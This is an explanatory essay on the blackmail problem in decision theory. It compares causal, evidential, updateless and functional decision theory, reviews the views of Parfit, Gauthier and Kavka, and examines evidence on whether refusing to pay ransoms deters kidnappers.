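# Blackmail, acausal decision theory and consequentialism

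## The blackmail problem and the terms of the debate

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, whatever the agent wants. Much of it concerns an agent facing an uncertain world alone, such as someone deciding whether to buy insurance. Blackmail adds a second agent, whose choices depend on what they expect the victim to do. Blackmail here means a demand backed by a threat to harm the victim in a way the blackmailer would not otherwise choose to. An agent known for giving in to such threats invites them. Several philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that a rational agent should adopt a rule of refusing and keep to it, even on an occasion when giving in would harm her less. Others think this is plainly a mistake. The dispute has led to another, about whether someone who chooses by such a rule is still a consequentialist, roughly, someone who judges choices by their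 results.

### Mechanical blackmail

Most of the disagreement can be set out with one case, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) call "the mechanical blackmail" in *Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet, which would do $1,000,000 of damage to both of them. Once the program starts, only the agent can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer wants the money but does not want to incriminate herself, so she first predicts whether the agent would pay on receiving a demand. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program, which automatically sends the agent a blackmail letter, if and only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once the letter has arrived, should the agent pay?

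Once an agent has received the blackmail letter, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000. But the blackmailer sends letters only to agents who would pay, so an agent who would refuse keeps both her money and her secret.

The program rules out bluffing, because the blackmailer has no further choice to make once it is running. In ordinary blackmail, the victim can hope that the blackmailer is bluffing, since carrying out the threat would hurt the blackmailer too.

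*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an earlier, similar case in which the victim is an AI system. The program has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher has obtained its source code. He has built a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus will activate unless the program wires him $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the program will pay.

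A perfect predictor makes for a slightly awkward puzzle, since an agent who would refuse never gets to hold the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. Suppose that she wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability 0.0009. A refuser then gets the letter 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average, while an agent who pays always gets the letter and always loses $1,000. Refusing still comes out ahead, though not by much. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, which is the demand divided by the harm. (The paper has agents paying at an error rate of "0.011%", evidently a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusal would cost only $110 on average.)

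The same calculation gives a very different answer for the stock-market virus. If the loss is exactly $150 million, refusing is better on average as long as the researcher mistakes a refuser for a payer less than two-thirds of the time, so even a mediocre predictor is accurate enough. The smaller the demand is relative to the threatened loss, the more accurate the predictor must be for refusing to be the better policy.

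The puzzle also has to exclude the future benefits of refusing. Most people who refuse blackmailers do so partly to discourage the next one, and there is nothing puzzling about that. Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the paper for a journal, excludes this reason by stipulation in a critical reply, *On Functional Decision Theory*. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain that she will never face anything similar again, so she must have some reason to refuse other than her future reputation.

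### Acts, policies and expected utility

A predictor is someone who forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose only that she bases her forecast on a representation she builds of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, so she needs no supernatural powers.

The predictor forecasts an act, which is what the agent does on one occasion, in this case wiring the money or not wiring it. A disposition is the agent's standing tendency to do one or the other if a letter came, and she can have it without ever receiving a letter. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each observation she might make. In mechanical blackmail she may observe a letter or no letter, and only the letter calls for a decision, so the only two policies worth comparing are "pay if a letter comes" and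 "refuse if a letter comes". The distinction matters because the best policy need not prescribe the act that looks best once the letter has arrived. Refusing is the better policy against a good enough predictor, even though paying loses the agent less once she has the letter.

To compare options under uncertainty, decision theorists use expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and dollars can stand in for it here. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

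EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the option, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, and P(o if a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes option *a*. The $900 loss above is calculated this way, as 0.0009 × $1,000,000. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the formula, but they disagree about what "if" means in it.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) takes the "if" to be about what an act causes. She chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected value, given what she now knows. When the letter arrives, she knows that the program is running, and she cannot change the fact that the blackmailer started it. Paying $1,000 will stop the program and refusing will let it run, so she pays.

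An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) treats her act as evidence about the world and chooses the act that gives the highest expected value, conditional on her choosing it. She too takes the letter as a known fact. Refusing would be evidence that she will lose $1,000,000, which is worse than losing $1,000, so she also pays. If the predictor is perfect, "the letter came and she refused" has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares handle this by having her ignore such options, which leaves only paying.

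The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast between the theories as one between efficacy and auspiciousness, since an act can be a sign of something good without helping to produce it. Mechanical blackmail does not show this contrast, because followers of both theories pay, but a related case from the same two papers does. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her, asking for $1,000. He explains that he sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. A follower of EDT pays because, given the letter, her paying would mean that the house is sound. A follower of CDT does not pay, because paying does nothing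 about termites. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "XOR blackmail" (XOR is the logician's "one or the other but not both"), though the name is loose, because the predictor makes no threat and did not cause any termites.

Followers of CDT and EDT both evaluate an act from their perspective at the time of decision, taking everything they have learned as settled. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) identifies this as a general commitment of standard decision theory. Two newer theories drop this commitment. A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that is best by the beliefs she held before any observation, then does what it prescribes. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Both refuse to pay a blackmailer who predicts their choices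 accurately enough, even after they receive the letter.

### Acausal links

People often call such reasoning acausal. The word describes a link between a choice and an outcome that the choice does not cause, and an accurate prediction is the simplest example. Suppose the blackmailer makes her forecast on Monday, the letter arrives on Tuesday and the agent decides on Wednesday. The decision cannot change the forecast. But if the blackmailer is a good predictor, the two will match, because on Monday she worked out what the agent's way of deciding would lead to on Wednesday.

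Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too, although no signal passes between them. They distinguish this from coincidence. Two calculators in different cities may both be pink, but if someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. On their view, the forecast depends on the agent's way of deciding as the displayed answers depend on arithmetic, and they deny that this requires backward causation. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this about the calculators, so the real disagreement is over whether a link of this sort gives anyone a reason to act.

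Philosophers knew of links of this kind long before anyone wrote about mechanical blackmail. In 1969 Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Followers of CDT take both boxes, since the contents are already fixed. Followers of standard EDT take only the opaque box, since doing so is strong evidence that it holds the million. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) traces such problems to acts that are evidence about the world beyond anything they cause. The predictor need not be perfect for an act to be evidence of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who can tell with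 90% accuracy whether the system they built will cooperate with them.

### Three kinds of exploitation

A common complaint against agents who pay blackmailers is that others can exploit them. Exploiting an agent means getting it to accept a loss by using knowledge of how it decides, which can be done in several ways.

Mechanical blackmail is exploitation by threat. The blackmailer creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, and she does so because she knows the agent will pay to escape it.

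A person can be exploited through an unfair bargain without any such danger. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing if they don't. If one of them knows that the other will accept any amount above zero, he can offer her $1 and keep the rest. She is a dollar better off than if they had never met, but she loses the larger share she could have had if he had expected her to reject a bad offer.

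A money pump is a series of trades that is certain to leave an agent worse off, even though she is willing to make each trade when it comes. In the standard example, she prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a dollar to swap any fruit for one she prefers. After three swaps, she has the fruit she started with and three dollars less. The trader only needs to know her preferences and offer the trades in the right order, without threatening her or bargaining hard.

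An agent with one of these weaknesses need not have the others, so each charge needs its own argument. A follower of CDT who pays a blackmailer $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000 is not thereby a money pump, and the same agent sends nothing to the man with the termite letter, whose scheme fits none of the three descriptions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one can turn a follower of CDT into a money pump, but they base this on her behaviour in a different puzzle and leave the construction out of the paper.

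### The word "consequentialist"

The other dispute is over whether agents who refuse are still consequentialists, a word with at least three uses. In moral philosophy, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties such as rightness depend only on consequences. Its best-known form is act consequentialism, on which an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. According to the entry, though, philosophers use the general word as a "family resemblance term" and do not agree on which theories it covers. Decision theorists often use the same word for a technical principle, separability, which requires that a choice depend only on what is still possible from that point on. Writers on AI use it more loosely, for any reasoning that picks actions by working out what they would lead to. An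 agent who refuses because refusers get fewer letters is thinking about results, so she is a consequentialist in the loose sense. But she violates separability, because she also gives weight to the possibility that no letter came, which is already closed. Whether she satisfies the moral definition depends on whether it is applied to the consequences of her act or of her policy.

### Where the idea came from

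The idea that someone can benefit from being the kind of person who does not respond to threats is much older than the decision theories that now incorporate it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by binding itself in advance, and even by being unable to hear or act on a threat. In the 1980s, philosophers considered what this implies for rationality. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, accepted that it may be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally, but held that the resulting acts are still irrational. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement*, replied in effect that if it is rational to have the disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

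The later versions came from people thinking about how to program a reasoner. In August 2009 Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code and a string of data as input and must return an output. Dai proposed that the algorithm should choose the output with the best consequences across all the programs it cares about, including any that merely predict it, and that it need not first update its beliefs on the input. This became known as updateless decision theory. Six days later Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, summarised his own related theory, in which an agent chooses as though it controls the logical output of an abstract computation. Functional decision theory, published in 2017, descends from both, and Yudkowsky and Soares list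 Gauthier and Dai among the writers who had explored similar ideas.

Academic philosophers have been slower to take it up. Schwarz recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. In the central case, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. Schwarz thinks she should of course pay, and that it doesn't help her now that a different sort of person would probably never have received the demand.

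## The view that a threatened agent should pay

On the orthodox view in decision theory, an agent who is holding the blackmailer's letter should pay. Let *p* be the probability, given everything she now knows, that the program is running and will publish her secret unless she stops it. Assuming that her payment does stop it, her two options compare as follows:

EU(pay) = −$1,000

EU(refuse) = −*p* × $1,000,000

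Paying is better whenever *p* is above 0.001. In mechanical blackmail the letter makes *p* equal to 1, so refusing costs her $999,000 more than paying. Even if she thought there was only one chance in a hundred that the letter was genuine, refusing would cost her $10,000 on average, ten times the demand.

This threshold is the same ratio of demand to harm that determines how accurate a predictor must be for refusing to be the better policy, but here it applies to whether this particular threat is real. The blackmailer's record of predicting who will refuse is irrelevant to the calculation, because it helped determine whether the agent would get a letter and she already has one.

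### Donald and Stormy

Schwarz illustrates the view with an ordinary case of blackmail. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out. If he refuses to pay hush money and exposes her as a blackmailer, everyone also learns what he did, and he would rather pay. Stormy can work this out, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If she had known that he would expose her whatever the consequences for him, she would have left him alone. Schwarz accepts that Donald would be better off if he were like that. He calls it "standard lore" in decision theory that people are sometimes better off being irrational, and he takes Donald's case to be an example.

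In Schwarz's example, a victim can escape ruin by paying $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so even a committed refuser might face the demand. Refusing would be useless as a signal because no other blackmailer will come along. The only remaining reason to refuse is that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz cannot see why that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed, since avoiding blackmail "isn't on the table". In a May 2020 comment, he made the more general point that how a situation came about is usually irrelevant to which choice in it is right.

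The $1 price makes the verdict vivid, but it also means that the example separates the two views only if the predictor is far better than "extremely reliable" suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only when the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer less than once in a million times. Against a blackmailer who makes this mistake once in ten thousand times, refusers lose $100 on average and payers lose $1, so someone who chose by policy would pay too. Some of the feeling that one should obviously pay may come from imagining a less accurate predictor.

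Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay the dollar, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, and he does not claim to have refuted anybody with this case.

### What the agent can control

Schwarz's later post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* gives a more general argument for judging only the present act. It starts from the principle that an agent should not choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. An agent who refuses after getting the letter violates this principle, since she knows that paying would leave her $999,000 better off. The rationale for the principle is that an agent's choice should make the most of her situation, and she can only do that with what she now controls.

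The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whose book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* the post discusses, thinks this proves too much. If the principle holds for single acts, he argues, it should also hold for sequences of acts, and followers of CDT sometimes violate the sequential version. In his example, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and an empty transparent box. A predictor has put $100 in the opaque box if he predicted she would take it alone. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, she must bet on whether his prediction was correct. A bet that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

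She is almost certain that he predicted correctly, so she will bet that way when the time comes. Suppose she takes only the opaque box and then makes this bet. She ends up with $125 if he predicted that she would take one box, and loses $75 if he predicted two. Had she taken both boxes and made the opposite bet, she would have won $175 in the first case and lost only $25 in the second. She would have been $50 better off whatever he had predicted, and she could have worked this out before she started.

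Schwarz replies that she never had that better combination as an option. When she chooses the boxes she cannot also place the later bet, and when she bets she cannot go back and choose different boxes. She should treat her future acts like those of another person. Two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better by keeping silent, but neither could bring that about alone, and an agent at two different times is in the same position. Likewise, the blackmail victim would be better off if she had never received a letter, but she cannot bring that about by refusing to pay.

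This position is consistent, but it means that a follower of CDT may knowingly make a series of choices that gives her a worse result than another series would have. Schwarz accepts this. Anyone who does not will want an explanation of how a person can choose a whole plan and then be rational in keeping to it.

### Rational irrationality

Someone can think it irrational to refuse once the threat has arrived and still have good reason to become a person who would refuse. Parfit's best-known example, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and hears the owner phoning the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. He says that unless the owner opens the safe and gives him the gold inside within five minutes, he will start shooting the owner's children, one by one. Giving him the gold would be dangerous, because he might kill the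 whole family before leaving to stop them from identifying his car. Ignoring him would also be dangerous, because he might kill one child to show that he is serious.

The owner happens to have a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it and soon reels about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and asking him, for that reason, to kill them. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee.

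Parfit thinks that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory of rationality. He also thinks that what the owner does under its influence is irrational, and he calls this a case of "rational irrationality". The two verdicts are consistent because they concern different acts. Taking the drug was the best thing the owner could do at the time. In a detail Parfit added later, the drugged owner burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, which achieves nothing for him.

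Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changes the story so that the crazy behaviour no longer has the benefit of convincing the robber that threats are useless. The robber sees the owner take the drug and already knows what it does, so nothing the owner does afterwards makes any difference to him. The drugged state still protects the family, but the acts it causes only do harm. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that such acts are rational merely because they come from a useful state.

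A blackmail victim who refuses with a clear head is more like a man in another of Parfit's cases than like the man who is temporarily insane. Two people share a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions from the other. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and tries to use them to enslave the other. The second man can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then the first man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational for the second man to become a threat-ignorer, but that it would be irrational for him to die rather than give up the coconut. The lapse plays the same role as the blackmailer's rare mistake in the letter case.

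According to Parfit, the man's safety depended on his disposition to refuse, not on any actual refusal. If he has to refuse, that is an unwelcome side effect of a disposition that was worth having. Gauthier rejects this separation of the act from the disposition.

Parfit replies that if the man cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut, this may excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it does not make the refusal rational. In the relevant sense the man could have acted otherwise, because only his own dispositions stopped him. It follows that people can be in situations where they cannot avoid acting irrationally, an odd consequence that Parfit had already accepted in *Reasons and Persons*. The owner of the safe, for example, acts irrationally if he leaves the drug alone, and if he takes it he will act irrationally a few minutes later.

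Believing that refusing is rational might also help a potential victim, because it would make it easier for her to become a refuser. Parfit denies that this is evidence that the belief is true. Suppose a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody can act rationally without being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. The belief would be worth having but still false. Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a related objection. Suppose that, by the standard self-interest theory, it is rational to adopt a belief that contradicts the theory. If the theory is true, the belief is false, and if the theory is false, its recommendation doesn't support the belief. This is a good objection to anyone who starts from self-interested acts and argues to the rationality of refusing, but it doesn't affect someone who thinks policies were the right thing to evaluate from the start.

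### Ways to avoid being blackmailed

A person who would pay once threatened can still try to prevent the threat, for example by binding herself in advance. Suppose she hears on Sunday that the blackmailer will predict on Monday whether she would pay. She can have her bank irreversibly block all transfers for a month, and make sure the blackmailer finds out. A follower of CDT has reason to do this, because the block causes the blackmailer to predict that she won't pay, and so prevents the letter. If the predictor is perfect, the block saves her $1,000. Against the fallible predictor whose mistakes cost refusers $900 on average, it saves her only $100 on average.

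By Tuesday it is too late for a block to help. If the program is already running, only payment can stop it, and blocking the account would prevent payment. So a follower of CDT who has not bound herself by then will leave her account open, even if no letter has come yet. She may never have had a chance to bind herself, because the blackmailer could have based her forecast on records of how the agent behaved before she had ever thought about blackmail. A block that the blackmailer does not know about can only hurt the agent, since she may get a letter and be unable to pay.

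Simply resolving to refuse is less secure than blocking an account. An agent who believes that she ought to pay once the letter arrives can predict that she will, and this may prevent her from sincerely intending to refuse. Parfit discusses a similar problem about nuclear deterrence, where it might be useful to intend to retaliate even though retaliating would be pointless and suicidal. He allows that someone can sometimes form such an intention while believing that it would be irrational to act on it, but she might need indirect methods such as drugs or hypnosis, which have their own disadvantages.

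She might instead refuse now to build a reputation that deters later blackmailers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the amounts involved. In mechanical blackmail, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying, and each later demand it prevents saves $1,000, so it would have to prevent 999 demands to break even. The stock-market program, however, faces a demand for $100 million and a loss of $150 million. Refusing costs an extra $50 million, so a better than even chance of preventing one more demand of the same size would justify it. But a reputation doesn't help if nobody hears about the refusal or if, as in Schwarz's $1 case, there will be no further blackmailers.

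The remaining remedy is to have different preferences. Schwarz points out that if Donald were so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than give in, refusing would be rational for him even under CDT. Stormy would then have no reason to blackmail him, as long as she could tell what he was like. Schwarz thinks that followers of CDT with a vengeful streak would rarely be blackmailed, and that evolution could have produced such people without giving them a new decision theory.

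The economist Robert Frank developed a similar idea in *Passions within Reason* (1988). In one example, a thief considers stealing a briefcase worth $200, whose owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. The thief can expect to get away with it if he believes the owner cares only about money, but he has reason to leave the briefcase alone if he believes the owner would be outraged enough to prosecute anyway. Frank argued that emotions can protect people because others can often detect them through facial expressions and other signs that are hard to fake.

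Preferences like these have to be strong. In mechanical blackmail, the agent would have to value defying the blackmailer at more than $999,000. A desire for revenge doesn't help against a blackmailer who would lose nothing by carrying out her threat, though pride might. People usually can't change what they care about at will, and by the time the letter arrives they have no reason to want to. If a blackmailer makes a mistake about proud Donald, she still ruins him, though he minds this less than he would have minded submitting. Donald's example doesn't solve the original puzzle either, because Yudkowsky and Soares are asking what someone who would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000 should do.

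### Whether refusing ransoms deters kidnappers

Governments that refuse to pay ransoms for hostages hope that their reputation will protect other citizens. Several researchers have studied whether it does, but their studies test the effect of reputation, not acausal reasoning. A kidnapper who has heard how a government dealt with earlier demands is responding to an ordinary cause, and a follower of CDT could support a policy of refusal because of its effects on future kidnappers. The studies therefore cannot settle whether it is rational to refuse in a case that no future kidnapper will hear about.

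The main evidence that concessions do harm comes from Brandt, George and Sandler's *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They applied a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events and estimates when their underlying rate shifted, to three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. Depending on the group, they estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

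One group consisted of the United States and the United Kingdom, which publicly refuse to pay. Another was the European Union without the United Kingdom, and the third was ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms, among them France, Germany and Italy. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reports how often kidnappers obtained concessions in each period:

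| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

So the comparison is between countries whose citizens' kidnappers got something about a tenth of the time and countries whose citizens' kidnappers got something a little under a quarter of the time. Even the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the government gave in, because families, companies or other governments may have paid. The second and third groups also share many members, so they do not provide two independent tests.

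By contrast, the think tank New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* reports no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Jenkins describes the study as covering 1,185 Western hostages held by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. New America counted 225 Americans kidnapped since 2001, compared with 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. It attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, which Jenkins also discusses, likewise found little sign that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality.

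These totals are weak evidence against deterrence. They are not adjusted for how many Americans or Italians were in dangerous places, and Jenkins himself suggests that Americans may top the list partly because so many of them are abroad. Geography could also distort the results of Brandt and colleagues. After 2001, al-Qaeda kidnappers took some of their victims in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find.

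Both sides could be partly right. If kidnappers take whichever Westerners they can find, a ransom paid for one hostage may encourage more kidnapping in general without making that hostage's compatriots special targets. Other countries' payments would then also endanger the citizens of countries that refuse to pay. This would not fully reconcile the studies, though, because Brandt and colleagues also conclude that Americans and Britons in particular were safer because their governments refused. According to Jenkins, they estimate that the median rate at which the two countries' citizens were kidnapped would have been 87% higher without the refusals.

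Jenkins is more confident that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusals prevent it, though he admits to being "on soft ground". In 1969 Brazil freed 15 prisoners to recover the American ambassador. In 1970 it freed 40 for the German ambassador, and later agreed to free 70 for the Swiss one. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, whose government refused to negotiate. When Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping most.

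The blackmailer in the letter case knows that a refuser will refuse, and wants only the money. Jenkins's explanation of why refusals may not deter kidnappers shows how much this assumes. Kidnappers may not know about a policy, may not believe it, or may want something that it does not deny them. Of the 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016 in the database that Jenkins uses, 18 were taken by remote tribal groups or lone individuals, who he doubts understood American policy. Unknown perpetrators took another 118. Most of these perpetrators seem to have been criminals after cash, who would not care whether it came from a government or a family. Other kidnappers had reason to doubt the policy, since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon. Terrorists who want publicity can get it without a ransom.

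Refusing to pay also seems to have harmed those already in captivity. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that jihadist groups freed eight out of ten hostages from the European Union, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Loertscher and Milton found that such groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. Jenkins thinks ransom policy explains only part of this difference, because these groups were also especially hostile to the United States. In mechanical blackmail, the agent who refuses suffers if the threat is carried out, but here the government refuses and the hostage suffers.

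## The view that a rational agent carries out its best plan

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent can be stuck with a disposition to act irrationally. They hold that an act is rational if it carries out a good plan or comes from a good disposition, even if another act would now be better for the agent. Most of them do not rely on acausal links. If an agent's plan to refuse protects her, it does so because she forms it and others detect it and decide not to threaten her. These philosophers still have to explain why she should carry out the plan once it has either deterred a threat or failed to.

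### Constrained maximization

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts an example from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together, but the neighbour will help only if she expects help in return. The farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once she has helped him he will gain nothing by helping her. She can work this out, so each harvests alone.

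In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier calls someone like the farmer a straightforward maximizer, who always does what is best for himself from that point on. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could safely cheat, provided she does better than she would with no cooperation. She doesn't cooperate with people she expects to cheat her.

Parfit sets out Gauthier's argument for being trustworthy. The argument is that because people are "translucent", meaning that they cannot reliably hide their intentions, others will shut straightforward maximizers out of profitable agreements, and trustworthy people will do better overall. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to be trustworthy. He then adds a step that Parfit rejects, that acts resulting from a rational disposition are themselves rational. On Gauthier's view, the agent maximizes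 when she chooses what sort of person to be, and her later acts are rational because they follow from that choice.

The argument assumes translucency, because an agent whose disposition others could not detect would do even better by seeming trustworthy and cheating. This condition is met when a blackmailer can predict her victim. But constrained maximization is a theory about cooperation, and Gauthier needed a further argument to extend it to threats.

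### The paradox of deterrence and the toxin puzzle

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Bluffing would probably fail, because the enemy would learn of it through leaks or spies. Yet if the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons against it. Kavka argues that forming the intention is right, though acting on it would be wrong. Intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, but this one has what he calls "autonomous effects", since it changes the enemy's behaviour even if the nation never acts on it.

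A second paradox is that a rational and good agent cannot intend to retaliate if she knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to. She can promise herself that she will retaliate, but Kavka thinks this is only trying to form the intention. A rational intention has to be based on her view of the reasons for the act, and here her reasons all concern the benefits of having the intention. He admits that few real situations are like this, because bluffing usually has some chance of success.

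Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, gives a case that involves no moral question and no enemy. An eccentric billionaire shows the agent a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She need not drink it to be paid, and by the afternoon she will already have the money if she is going to get it, so drinking would only make her ill. But if she can see tonight that she will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how she can intend to.

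Gauthier thinks she should drink the toxin. She would surely accept an uncomfortable night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to pour the toxin into her mouth, if that were the only way to convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink it would get her the same money without the discomfort.

The couch example supports Gauthier less than it seems to, because everyone agrees that the intention is worth a day's illness, and someone strapped down doesn't choose to drink. His better argument is against the rival view, on which a rational agent must get around her own rationality to get the million. He thinks it is a mistake to accept an account of rationality that defeats her own aims if another account lets her simply decide. Parfit replies, as he does in the case of the drugged householder, that a theory can recommend becoming irrational without being false.

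Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) places Kavka and David Lewis among those in the dispute over nuclear weapons who treat making a threat and carrying it out as logically independent questions. Gauthier held that if it is rational to make a threat, carrying it out needs no separate justification, though he later changed his mind.

### Which commitments to keep

Gauthier's 1994 theory includes a test for whether an agent should keep a past commitment that rules out some of her present options. She compares how well she expects her life to go if she does the best thing compatible with the commitment to how well she expects it would have gone if she had made no such commitment. If the first is at least as good, she should keep the commitment, even if breaking it would now be better for her. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish and she should do whatever is best from here.

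Suppose an agent offers $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50. If it is worth more than $100 to her, she should pay after receiving it, even if she could get away with not paying, because she is still better off than if she had made no offer. But if she promises to meet someone whatever happens, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, she should break the promise. By the same test, she should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are clearly better than neither.

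Threats usually fail this test. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farmers maintain a lane together. The first decides to stop contributing, since the second needs the lane and will repair it alone. The second threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. If the threat doesn't work and he carries it out, he has no usable lane, whereas without the threat he would have had a lane and a larger repair bill. So he should not carry out the threat, and because he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make it either.

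Threats differ from promises because of when the agent has to act. She has to keep a promise to return help only after she has received the help, so the promise has already worked, whereas she has to carry out a threat only if it has failed. Gauthier had earlier argued that she should carry out the threat if issuing it was rational given what she knew then. He came to think that this ignores the fact, which she has since learned, that issuing the threat did not make her life go better.

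This restriction also rules out some useful promises. Gauthier supposes that the farmer's life will rate 5 on some scale if nobody helps him. If he and his neighbour help each other, it will rate 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, an average of 6.4. He would like to promise his help, but if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him with 0 instead of 5, so he would break it. The neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. If he will keep his word only when he is lucky, she can expect an average of only 8 from helping him, so she doesn't.

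To solve this, Gauthier lets the agent adopt a policy covering many promises or threats. She should then keep a promise that has turned out badly, or execute a failed threat, as long as she is better off than if she had never had the policy. A firm might retaliate against a price-cutter at a loss because its policy of retaliation has been profitable overall. But the policy may not include what he calls an "apocalyptic" threat, however unlikely she is to have to execute it. Executing such a threat would lose her more than the policy had gained her or could be expected to gain her.

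### Carrying out a threat and refusing one

Gauthier says little about the victim's side, except that "a policy of threat resistance" may be the rational response to people who make threats. His test nevertheless implies that the victim of mechanical blackmail should pay. Suppose she resolves on Sunday to refuse, and the letter comes on Tuesday because the blackmailer has made a mistake. If she keeps her resolution, she loses $1,000,000. If she had never made it, she would have received the letter and paid $1,000. Keeping the resolution would leave her worse off than never having made it, so she should abandon it. She can foresee this on Sunday, so she can't sincerely resolve to refuse, and a blackmailer who predicts well will send her the letter.

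So in a one-off case, refusing a threat fails Gauthier's test for the same reason that carrying one out does. His later theory, like CDT, implies that the victim in such a case should give in. This is surprising, because defenders of refusal regard him as a forerunner.

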